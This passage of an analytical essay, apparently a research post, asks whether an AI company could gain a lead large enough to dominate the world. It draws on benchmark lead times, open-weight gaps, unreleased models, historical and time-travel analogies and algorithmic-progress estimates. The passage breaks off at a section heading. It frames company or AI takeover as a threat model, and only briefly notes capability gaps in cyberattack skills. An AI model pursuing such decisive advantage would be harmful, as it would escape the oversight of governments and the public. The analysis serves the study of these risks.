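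In the toy model, a company can hoard its ideas at no cost. Christiano, replying to the 2019 essay, argued that hoarding would be expensive. Companies sell the use of their inventions and spend the money on further inventions, so if a company refuses to sell, its research budget falls behind those of its competitors. It also loses the chance to trade for other companies' private innovations. Christiano thought most projects use such innovations extensively, but the toy model leaves them out. For example, an AI company can run its software on the most advanced chips without knowing how to make them, as long as it has something to offer in return.

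An invented example shows how quickly lost income could matter. Two companies can each afford to find 10 new ideas in the first year. One hoards its ideas and lives on a fixed yearly sum from its investors. The other sells products, and its research budget doubles every year. After three years the hoarder has found 30 ideas and the seller 70 (10 + 20 + 40). Even if half of the seller's ideas become public through its products, it still has 35 that nobody else can use, against the hoarder's 30. With slower growth or worse leaks, the hoarder could have more. If the seller's budget grew by only 50 per cent a year, for example, it would find 47.5 ideas and keep about 24 to itself.

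Christiano acknowledged that ambitious AI projects in 2019 hardly traded with anyone. He thought this was because they had little of value to sell, and he expected projects that traded to be "radically faster" than those that didn't once the technology became important. He thought this would hold even if every innovation were public, because AI projects also need physical capital.

Kokotajlo answered that this is true only in the long run, and that a company that seemed close to human-level AI could easily find rich investors willing to wait. He added that militaries routinely keep their technology to themselves, and that companies sometimes do so even in very competitive industries.

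Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, doubted that patient investors would be enough. If AI were making the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he expected at least 10 per cent of world output to go into AI research. That share of today's output is about $12 trillion a year, and Dai did not see how even Google could keep up without making some short-term profit. Kokotajlo largely conceded, writing that in such a boom the people who could afford a leading project one year would be far poorer than those funding AI research the next, so a hoarder's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. He suggested governments as funders instead, because their tax revenue would grow with the economy.

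Dai also suggested that, instead of relying on patience or taxes, a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This is now the normal way to sell the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as models with "API access", which means customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back but never receive the model itself. Reuters reported $65 billion in annualised revenue for Anthropic, which suggests that a company can earn a great deal this way.

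So Christiano's point about income is much weaker now than it was in 2019. But sellers do give up some advantage, because every customer, including a rival laboratory or a foreign company, can use the model on its own problems and may learn something about the method from the answers. A company that sells its best AI to everyone knows more than its customers about how to build the next one, but it can't do more than they can with the current one. To get a large capability ratio over the rest of the world, it would have to keep its best systems for itself.

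### How long the best models stay ahead

In 2019 nobody could check the assumption that AI projects would often be 0.3 to 3 years ahead of their rivals, but such leads can now be measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

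The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands" 17 times. That makes competition between companies look fiercer than it was, because sometimes one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so the company led for 194 days in a row before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025. GPT-5 led for only 61 days before OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. Judging by Epoch AI's scores, the first model from another company to beat GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out.

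A developer's clock-time lead on the day it releases a model is the time another company takes to beat that model, at least among public models. By this measure, OpenAI was nearly a year ahead with GPT-4 and about 100 days ahead with both o1 and GPT-5. Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. If it counted only statistically significant changes, several of these leads would be somewhat longer.

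By late May 2026 the top companies were closer still. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, the best Google model 156.6 and the best Anthropic model 156.2. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's lead of about three points amounted to two to three months, though the margins of error were wider than the lead. These scores leave out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had not yet gone on general release. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

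By Kokotajlo's rule that the necessary lead is 30/k years, a lead of 100 days is enough only if the world is changing at least 110 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, which is beyond the top of his range. GPT-4's lead of almost a year would have been enough at 31 times the industrial pace, but nobody was claiming in 2023 that the world was changing that fast. If a small contender needs a lead equivalent to 50 to 100 years at the industrial pace, as Kokotajlo guessed for Estonia, a company 100 days ahead would need the world to be changing about 180 to 365 times as fast as it did then.

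Companies may not still be 100 days ahead when the pace gets that high. If Kokotajlo's correction is right, leads measured in clock time will shrink as progress accelerates, and there may already be a sign of this. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A rival 8 points behind used to need a year to catch up and now needs a little over six months. If OpenAI had kept the lead in points that it had with GPT-4, the acceleration alone would have cut its lead in time from 352 days to about 190. Its later leads were closer to 100 days, so competitors must also have closed some of the gap in points. This is only one comparison, and GPT-4 was an unusually large step forward.

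### How far behind everyone else is

Governments and smaller companies that can't build a leading model may still be able to download a good one. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Its developer can't take it back after releasing it. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one is therefore a rough measure of how far a leading company is ahead of everyone else, including people with no AI laboratory.

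Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. If it had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average would have been six months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the gap was three months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the true gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. This may be because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

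A different index gives a similar result for the end of the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a public closed model had first reached the same score as each new open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. The best open-weight model at the start of December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

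This is far from the case that started the debate, in which one company is three years ahead of everyone else. For that to happen today, every rival company and open-weight developer would have to make no progress for most of those three years, or the leader would have to be hiding something very large.

National rivals are somewhat further behind than the best open-weight models are now. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Seven months would satisfy Kokotajlo's first claim if change were about 51 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. But this is a whole country's lead over its main competitor. No single American company had that lead to itself, and the companies that produced it were often within a few months of one another.

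### Leads in particular skills

A company's lead in one skill can be larger than its lead on an index of general capability. If a company hoped to dominate through cyberweapons, its lead in hacking would matter more than its average lead across 50 benchmarks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

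The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test behind this range. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking encryption. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025, about seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence, since it ran fewer scenarios and could not tell whether models failed because they lacked hacking skill or could not plan over a long attack.

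A more recent estimate is at the upper end of that range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on an Epoch AI index of only cyber tests. The highest-scoring open-weight model is GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested.

Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the task. The security company Semgrep tested how well GLM-5.2 and several Claude models detected one common type of software flaw. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, and the best of the Claude models scored 37 per cent. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. Attackers need that ability, so the leader was much further ahead in the skill that mattered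 most for attack than the detection scores suggested.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's review had predicted something like this by assuming that the easy discoveries in any field come first and that different projects concentrate on different fields. Each new capability would then improve quickly when someone first pursued it seriously, and more slowly later. So a company might be far ahead of its rivals in one important skill but level with them or behind in others.

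### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements compare public models, but a company's real lead depends on the models it has internally. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Raschka adds that these developers may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. There seems to be no public measurement of how far internal models are ahead of public ones, though individual cases give some idea.

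OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released a modified version 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. That delay is longer than the 98 days for which o1 led the index. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations were already using it to fix their software before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

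This kind of delay adds to a company's lead over its rivals only if the rivals release their own models sooner after finishing them. Suppose one company's public models are two months ahead of another's. If both companies hold their models back for four months, the real gap is still two months. If the leader waits four months and the rival only one, the real gap is five months. Governments and customers have no unreleased models of their own, so the company's lead over them grows by the full delay.

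SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many others to have models of the same class as Mythos within six to 12 months. At least one rival, OpenAI, was quicker on some tests. Its GPT-5.6 did better than Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws, and it did better than Anthropic's later Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated network attack, reported in July. So OpenAI caught up in these skills about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had that model working before April, and OpenAI had GPT-5.6 before releasing it, so the gap between the two laboratories could have been longer or shorter.

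## A company sent back in time

No AI company has a three-year lead to study, so the time-travel comparison has to serve as a substitute. A nation or company that arrives from the future has its whole lead at once, which makes it easier to see what else it would need to dominate the world.

### Germany in 1910

Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine the havoc if all of 1939 Germany arrived in 1910. A commenter replied that Germany's ability to wage war would collapse almost at once, because the world of 1910 lacked the trade and transport it depended on. Kokotajlo thought Germany could conquer western Europe before its economy failed and then use the captured industry. Failing that, he thought, it could spend a year or two reorganising its economy and then conquer the world. The commenter answered that Germany's reserves of fuel and ammunition would run out before it finished the conquest, and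 that the factories and oil wells of 1910 could not replenish them. Kokotajlo, who called himself "just an armchair general", conceded that this might be right.

German oil figures support part of each position. Germany used about 6.6 million tons of oil in 1938, nearly a fifth of what the world had produced in 1907, and imported three-quarters of it. Venezuela, one of its main suppliers, had no oil industry in 1910. According to Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, Germany ended 1939 with about 940,000 tons of aviation fuel, petrol and diesel. That stock would have lasted 12 weeks at Germany's 1940 rate of use.

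But an army can do a lot in 12 weeks. Germany defeated France and the Low Countries in six, and those opponents had tanks and aircraft of their own. From the invasion of Poland to the fall of France, the German armed forces burned about 40,000 barrels of fuel a day, roughly as much as German plants were making from coal. Those plants and the coal mines would travel back in time with the rest of the country. Most of the infantry still depended on horses, more than 5,000 to a division, and Europe in 1910 had plenty of horses and oats.

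The real campaigns also relied on captured supplies, which would be much scarcer in 1910. Germany seized about 7 million barrels of fuel in the countries it overran in 1940, and by that summer half of its infantry divisions were using captured trucks. As one participant in the discussion recalled it, *Supplying War* (1977), Martin van Creveld's history of military logistics, argues that European armies largely lived off the land and the enemy's equipment until the First World War, when guns and railways differed too much between countries for that to work. An army 30 years ahead of its enemies would face an extreme form of this problem, since none of their shells or spare parts would fit its guns and vehicles.

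So Germany could probably have fuelled a short war in Europe, but Kokotajlo's claim was about the whole world. In 1907 the United States produced 63 per cent of the world's oil and Russia more than 23 per cent. The fields Germany could most easily reach, in Romania and Austrian Galicia, produced between 6 and 7 per cent. That would have been enough for the army of 1940, but not for a fleet and an air force also fighting across the Atlantic. Kokotajlo's second plan, in which Germany first rebuilds its economy around what is available, seems more realistic than conquering the world in one campaign.

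### Afghanistan

The same commenter offered the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as a real case with a gap of about 30 years. Most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989. Counting from that date, the gap was only 12 years, but many of the designs, such as the Kalashnikov rifle and the T-55 tank, dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

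The Taliban government lost Kabul in less than six weeks and its last major city within about two months. But American forces spent almost 20 years fighting an insurgency, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a political defeat but wasn't sure what it implied about AI.

The American war in Afghanistan may be weaker evidence against a company's ability to rule the world than it first appears. The United States was not trying to annex Afghanistan, it held back its most destructive weapons, and its enemies could shelter in Pakistan. Opponents of a power that had defeated the whole world would have no such refuge. Still, American technology won the battles quickly but did not produce a government that could survive without American troops, even though the United States had more than ten times Afghanistan's population. A company that won a war would have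 to govern with far fewer people.

### Companies without their suppliers

Germany would arrive with its mines, its steelworks and 80 million people, but a company would bring only its own staff and property. Suppose Supermarine, the British maker of the Spitfire fighter, goes from 1940 to 1910. It can design and build better wings and fuselages than anyone else in the world. But it has no engines, guns or propellers of its own, because it buys them from Rolls-Royce and other companies. It also needs strong aluminium alloys, which are barely available in 1910. The German metallurgist Alfred Wilm patented the first of them, duralumin, only the year before.

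Fuel would be an even bigger problem. The Spitfire's Merlin engine produced 1,030 horsepower in combat on 87-octane petrol and 1,310 on 100-octane. Refiners used tetraethyl lead to make the better fuel, and American chemists did not discover until 1921 that it stops engines from knocking. Even in 1940, Britain could not make enough 100-octane fuel, so its air force depended on imports. The government had planned to produce 16,000 barrels a day, but its first refinery for the purpose was making only 650 a day by the end of 1939.

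Supermarine's engineers would still know much that nobody else knew in 1910. They could probably design excellent aircraft from wood, steel tubing and the best engines available. But to build them in large numbers, the company would need other manufacturers and a customer that could pay for an air force. That customer would be the British government, which could also requisition the factory.

A modern chip maker would be even more helpless. If TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, went from 2026 to 1996 with all its factories, it could run them only until its supplies ran out. Its newest production lines depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need German mirrors and lasers that nobody made in 1996. The factories process silicon discs 300 millimetres across, but the standard size then was 200. TSMC also relies on its customers to design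 the chips it makes, and in 1996 they were designing chips with a few million transistors rather than the tens of billions in today's.

TSMC could instead buy 1996 equipment and use it better than anyone else. For example, it would know before IBM's 1997 announcement that copper wiring was about to replace aluminium. Such knowledge would put it some years ahead, but not 30. Taiwan's government would still control its electricity and water.

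Another online discussion was about whether a modern steel company could go back in time and ruin Andrew Carnegie, the dominant American steelmaker of the 1890s. One participant estimated that Carnegie was five to ten years ahead of his competitors, while the modern company would be about a hundred years ahead in metallurgy, tools and organisation. Another replied that the company would lack computer-controlled machine tools and ultrasonic testing, and might not have enough electricity to run its plant. It would also soon run out of iron, coke and alloying metals, because modern companies keep little in stock and rely on frequent deliveries. Carnegie could hire away its staff, buy the company, or persuade the railways to hold up its supplies.

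The sceptic thought that the US Steel of 1968 might be able to compete with the company Carnegie ran in 1899, but doubted that the US Steel of 2018 could. Since about 1980, companies have handed more and more of their work, and much of the knowledge behind it, to suppliers. If this is right, a company from further in the future might do worse, because it can do less by itself. The first participant accepted that the company might have to abandon many of its tools, but still expected its employees' knowledge of a further century of science to be worth a lot.

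### Software on old machines

A software company can take its entire product with it, but has to run it on the computers it finds. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested how well this works by running old and new SAT solvers on a 1999 PC and on a 2019 machine. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of the 200 problems in the benchmark.

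| Most problems solved by one program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

A company that took the new solvers back to 1999 would therefore solve 106 problems, while the best program of the time solved 73. That is a clear lead, but only 33 of the 122 additional problems that two decades of progress made solvable. Faster hardware alone accounts for 20, and the remaining 69 require both new software and new hardware. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give different results. They also had to leave out newer problems that were too large for the old machine, which probably favoured the company.

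In chess, the lead is easier to express in years. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played on older computers by limiting the number of positions it could examine. It seemed that the program would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994. A follow-up with better data on the speed of old machines, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), moved the date to 1997. The PC programs actually available did not reach that level until about 2006, so a company that took Stockfish 8 back 19 years would have had a lead of about nine years.

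The company's lead would be smaller on slower machines. In the 2020 experiment, halving the computing power of the chess program Stockfish lowered its rating by only 14 points when it had plenty, but the last halving lowered it by 335. The experiment also included Leela Chess Zero, which is based on a neural network, the kind of software behind today's AI. On an old processor, Leela needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach the same high level, and some of the oldest machines might be unable to run such a network at all.

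Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried something similar with a neural network in 2022. He rebuilt a 1989 program by Yann LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits, using a substitute for the lost original data. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then applied methods developed since 1989, without enlarging the network, and cut the errors to 32. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the original workstation instead of three. Using about seven times as much training data reduced the errors to 24, but in 1989 someone would have had to pay for the extra labelling. Many other modern methods help only much larger networks, and Karpathy concluded that he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

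The same difficulty applies to language models, and there it may be much larger. A widely cited estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more computation they then needed. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. From other published work, they estimated less than another tenfold for the rest. The total was therefore below 100-fold, which is fewer than seven of the roughly 14 doublings in a 22,000-fold gain.

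Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as computation increases. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They calculate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation common in 2017, but this extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters. If they are right, a laboratory that went from 2023 back to 2012 would have all the knowledge it needed but could not use much of its advantage until it had far more computing power.

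### How an AI company differs from a time traveller

A real AI company develops alongside the rest of the world, so its suppliers exist. It can buy current chips, hire trained engineers and rent data centres instead of running its programs on computers from 30 years ago. In this respect the thought experiment makes a leader's position look too difficult. But the same suppliers serve its rivals. Supermarine's opponents in 1910 would have had no good engines either, whereas an AI company's rivals have the same chips and electricity as it does. Its lead therefore consists only of what it makes or knows itself.

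A time traveller also knows which ideas will work. Karpathy could choose from 33 years of tested methods and skip the failures. A company at the front of its field has to try ideas to learn which ones fail, and its successes help its followers even if it reveals no details, because they learn that a goal is achievable. A lead is therefore harder to build than the thought experiment suggests.

The strongest reason to think an AI company would do better than Supermarine is that AI has more uses than a fighter aircraft. Supermarine's aircraft could not help it solve a fuel shortage, but a sufficiently capable AI might help a company design a substitute for a missing material, find another supplier or write the software that a partner needs. The company would still need laboratories and factories to turn designs into goods, and their owners could refuse to cooperate. Even so, it would have more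 ways around a shortage than any of the time travellers above.

### Companies that were years ahead

In 2019 Kokotajlo asked for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors, preferably in a field that others wanted to enter. One respondent suggested Google, arguing that even a competitor with unlimited money would probably need more than three years to match its search engine and infrastructure. The respondent's informal evidence was that they had been using DuckDuckGo, a rival that had been trying for over a decade, and found its results much worse.

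Another answer was Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's research centre in California. Its researchers had the Alto, a personal computer with windows and a mouse, in 1973. Apple's Macintosh brought the same ideas to a mass market 11 years later. PARC had stayed ahead partly by spending heavily to give each researcher a computer. The respondent explained that once manufacturers mass-produced PCs, any business could buy equipment as good as PARC's. Xerox's managers also failed to see how much the inventions were worth outside the copier business.

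Rockets and chip-making machines are more recent examples. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and no other company did so until Blue Origin in November 2025, almost ten years later. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chip makers were using them in mass production by 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated the necessary light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips, which would make ASML's lead about 11 years.

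So companies can stay ahead for three years or even ten, as Kokotajlo supposed. But none of these companies came close to ruling a country, let alone the world, partly because each led in a single product. A customer who depends on Google for search or on SpaceX for launches does not have to obey them in anything else.

Their host states could also control how they used their leads. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from exporting its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. In 1956 AT&T, the telephone company whose laboratory invented the transistor, settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents without charge and to stay out of most other businesses.

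SpaceX's lead has given it real but limited bargaining power with the American government. When President Trump and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most of them vital. SpaceX was too useful to punish easily, but it also needed the government's money and permission to fly.

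These cases don't refute Kokotajlo's claim, which requires a lead of at least 30 years at the pace of the industrial era. A company ten years ahead in rockets has at most a third of that lead, and in only one technology. An AI company would need a much larger technological lead than SpaceX or ASML has, even if it built that lead in less time.

A long lead may also mean that nobody else wanted to do the same thing. One respondent to Kokotajlo's question wrote that it is often hard to distinguish a project that is far ahead from one that is "off on a weird tangent". NASA could be called 50 years ahead in landing people on the Moon, but for most of that time other countries, and eventually the United States itself, thought it not worth the cost. Well-funded competitors who are three years behind may be waiting to see whether the technology is worth pursuing.

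The respondent's other example was stealth aircraft, which he thought rival countries had never invested in heavily. China eventually built one, the J-20, which entered service in 2017, 34 years after the United States began operating stealth aircraft. This is probably the closest real case to having a single military technology from 30 years in the future. Even with it, the United States, already the world's strongest military power, could not dominate other nuclear powers.

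Several companies and governments are openly competing to build the best AI, so neglect does not explain the leads of a few months between them. Neglect could explain a longer lead in some unusual approach. Another respondent knew of projects working on human-level AI that had made impressive theoretical advances without attracting attention. But he could not tell whether any was three years ahead, because that would have required knowing what all the others were doing.

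## Whether a software lead is a technology lead

How much a software lead is worth depends on how much AI progress comes from hardware that everyone can buy, because rivals can partly make up for worse software by using more hardware. The commenter who first proposed sending a company back in time worried about this.

*Effective compute* combines hardware and software in one measure. It is physical computation multiplied by *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability that a given amount of computation yields. Better software raises algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI explains in a newsletter on software progress that a method that reduces the computation needed to reach the same capability works like a larger computing budget. If it halves the computation, effective compute doubles.

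### From software years to overall years

Suppose a leader and a follower have equal computing power, which grows by a factor of h every year, and software improves by a factor of s every year at both companies. If the leader's software is L years ahead, the leader has s^L times as much effective compute. The follower gains from both hardware and software, so its effective compute grows by a factor of h × s a year. It reaches the leader's present level after T years, where

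(h × s)^T = s^L

Taking logarithms gives the leader's overall lead:

T = L × log(s) / [log(s) + log(h)]

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For software, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew about threefold a year.

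With these figures, a company three years ahead in software has 27 (3³) times as much effective compute as its rival. The rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so it reaches the company's current level in about 1.2 years. In that time its software improves 3.8-fold and its computing power grows 7.1-fold, which multiply to about 27.

The leader's present advantage is still 27-fold after the conversion. But the whole field makes that much progress in 1.2 years, so the leader is like a company that has travelled back 1.2 years instead of three. By Kokotajlo's rule, a 1.2-year lead is enough only if the world is changing about 25 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, compared with 10 times for a three-year lead.

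The historical record gives nearly the same discount. Ho and colleagues, who estimated the 22,000-fold gain in software, compare it with a roughly million-fold growth in physical computation between 2014 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, software accounted for 42 per cent of the total growth, so a company one year ahead in software alone would have been about five months ahead overall.

### How fast software improves

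More recent estimates of software progress are higher, which makes a software lead worth more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models from many benchmarks on a single capability scale. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models share a recipe, they measured how much the score rose with extra computation. They used this to estimate how much of the best models' improvement came from something other than computation. Their central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 6 a year, but the estimates across the three families range from 1 to 50.

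Their scores also allow a rough check on the formula. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and would have gained about 0.3 with no increase in computation. Software therefore accounts for roughly 54 per cent of the progress, close to the formula's 53 per cent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper looked for the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least computation. The computation needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or 60 by a weighted average. An article in the Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

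| Software growth per year | Advantage from a three-year software lead | Overall lead | Pace needed for domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27-fold | 1.2 years | 25 times the industrial pace |
| 6 times | 216-fold | 1.6 years | 19 times |
| 10 times | 1,000-fold | 1.8 years | 17 times |
| 16 times | 4,096-fold | 1.9 years | 16 times |

Even at MIRI's 60 times a year, a three-year software lead would be worth only about 2.2 years.

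The 16-fold figure may overstate how quickly a leader's software improves, though. MIRI measured *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, which describes followers better than leaders. If the leader built its 27-fold advantage at 3 times a year and the follower's software improves 16 times a year, the follower reaches the leader's current level in about 14 months. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, may explain part of the difference between the two rates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. A leader could prevent followers from distilling its best models by keeping them private.

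These estimates are also poorly suited to studying leads. The Epoch AI newsletter, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, acknowledges that the estimate's statistical model treated every laboratory's software as equally good on any given date, which rules out the kind of lead in question here. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

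### A rival with a fixed budget

"Hardware that everyone can buy" is also an odd description of computation that grows fivefold a year, because most of that growth comes from spending more. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the observed growth.

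So the follower in the example catches up in 1.2 years only if it increases its spending about 4.6-fold in that time. If a follower's budget is fixed, its computing power per training run grows only as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, and it needs about 2.2 years to match a three-year software lead. A university or a small country would therefore take nearly twice as long to catch up as a rival laboratory with rich investors would.

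The commenter's argument applies best to the rivals most likely to stop a leading company from dominating, because they can afford more chips.

### When better software needs more hardware

All of this depends on treating software and hardware as independent multipliers, so that a method that saves half the computation in a small training run also saves half in a large one. Ho and colleagues made this assumption in 2025 but did not have enough data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the assumption fails for the largest improvements. Their experiments suggested that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale.

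Software gains between 2012 and 2023 came to an estimated 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs. Two changes account for 88 per cent of this in logarithmic terms: the transformer and a correction to how developers divided computation between larger models and more training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scales. Software improvements also overlap. In small models they gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7-fold.

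A secret idea of this kind becomes more valuable as hardware improves. Suppose Google had kept the transformer to itself in 2017 and nobody else had thought of it. At the scale of computation common that year, a rival using the older LSTM design would have needed about 77 times as much computation to match it. If the computation available grew fivefold each year, closing that gap would have taken 2.7 years. At 2023 scales, the rival would have needed at least 352 times as much, or at least 3.6 years of growth, so Google's lead would have lengthened by almost a year without any new ideas.

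Most ideas help far less than the transformer did. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together gave about a 2.6-fold gain, and a rival without any of them could have caught up in about seven months by using more computation alone. An average growth rate of 3 times a year hides this difference. A company three years ahead might have discovered the next transformer or only made minor refinements.

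Gundlach and colleagues make the related point that measured progress depends on the method used for comparison. In one of their examples, efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when they compare a series of modern models with LSTMs. When they compare the same models with ordinary transformers, it doesn't grow at all, because the newer design gives the same twofold advantage at every scale. A leader's software can therefore seem to be improving quickly when compared with an obsolete method, while gaining nothing on the methods its rivals use.

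How much a follower gains from a leader's secrets also depends on how much computation the follower has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at very small amounts of computation, a decade of algorithmic progress might yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of chips. Someone who stole the best methods but had few chips would get only a small part of their value.

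The Epoch AI newsletter points out, however, that these results extrapolate a trend to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than any in the study. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which would be surprising if software gains always needed larger scale. Better training data may be a more likely explanation, and the newsletter cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most software progress comes from data.

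If Millidge is right, some of what these estimates count as software is also for sale. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Even if a leader keeps its own data private, a rival can hire the same supplier to produce similar data.

### Chips for experiments

Software leads also depend on hardware because researchers need computers to find out which ideas work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. Other laboratories show the same pattern.

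Small experiments do not always show whether a method will work at large scale. The Epoch AI newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other methods might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, in which case a laboratory with few chips would discard them.

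OpenAI's spending shows that it considers experiments worth their cost, but not how many discoveries it would lose with half the chips. If it would lose many, the company with more hardware this year will probably have better software next year. A follower without access to chips would then fall behind first in the size of its models and later in its ideas. Whether a lead grows by itself depends partly on how far AI researchers could get around the need for chips.

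Hoarding also frees up chips, which makes it more attractive than the lost income alone suggests. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computation to serve customers. A company that sold nothing could do the same amount of research with about half as many chips, although it would need another way to pay for them.

### Whether everyone can buy the hardware

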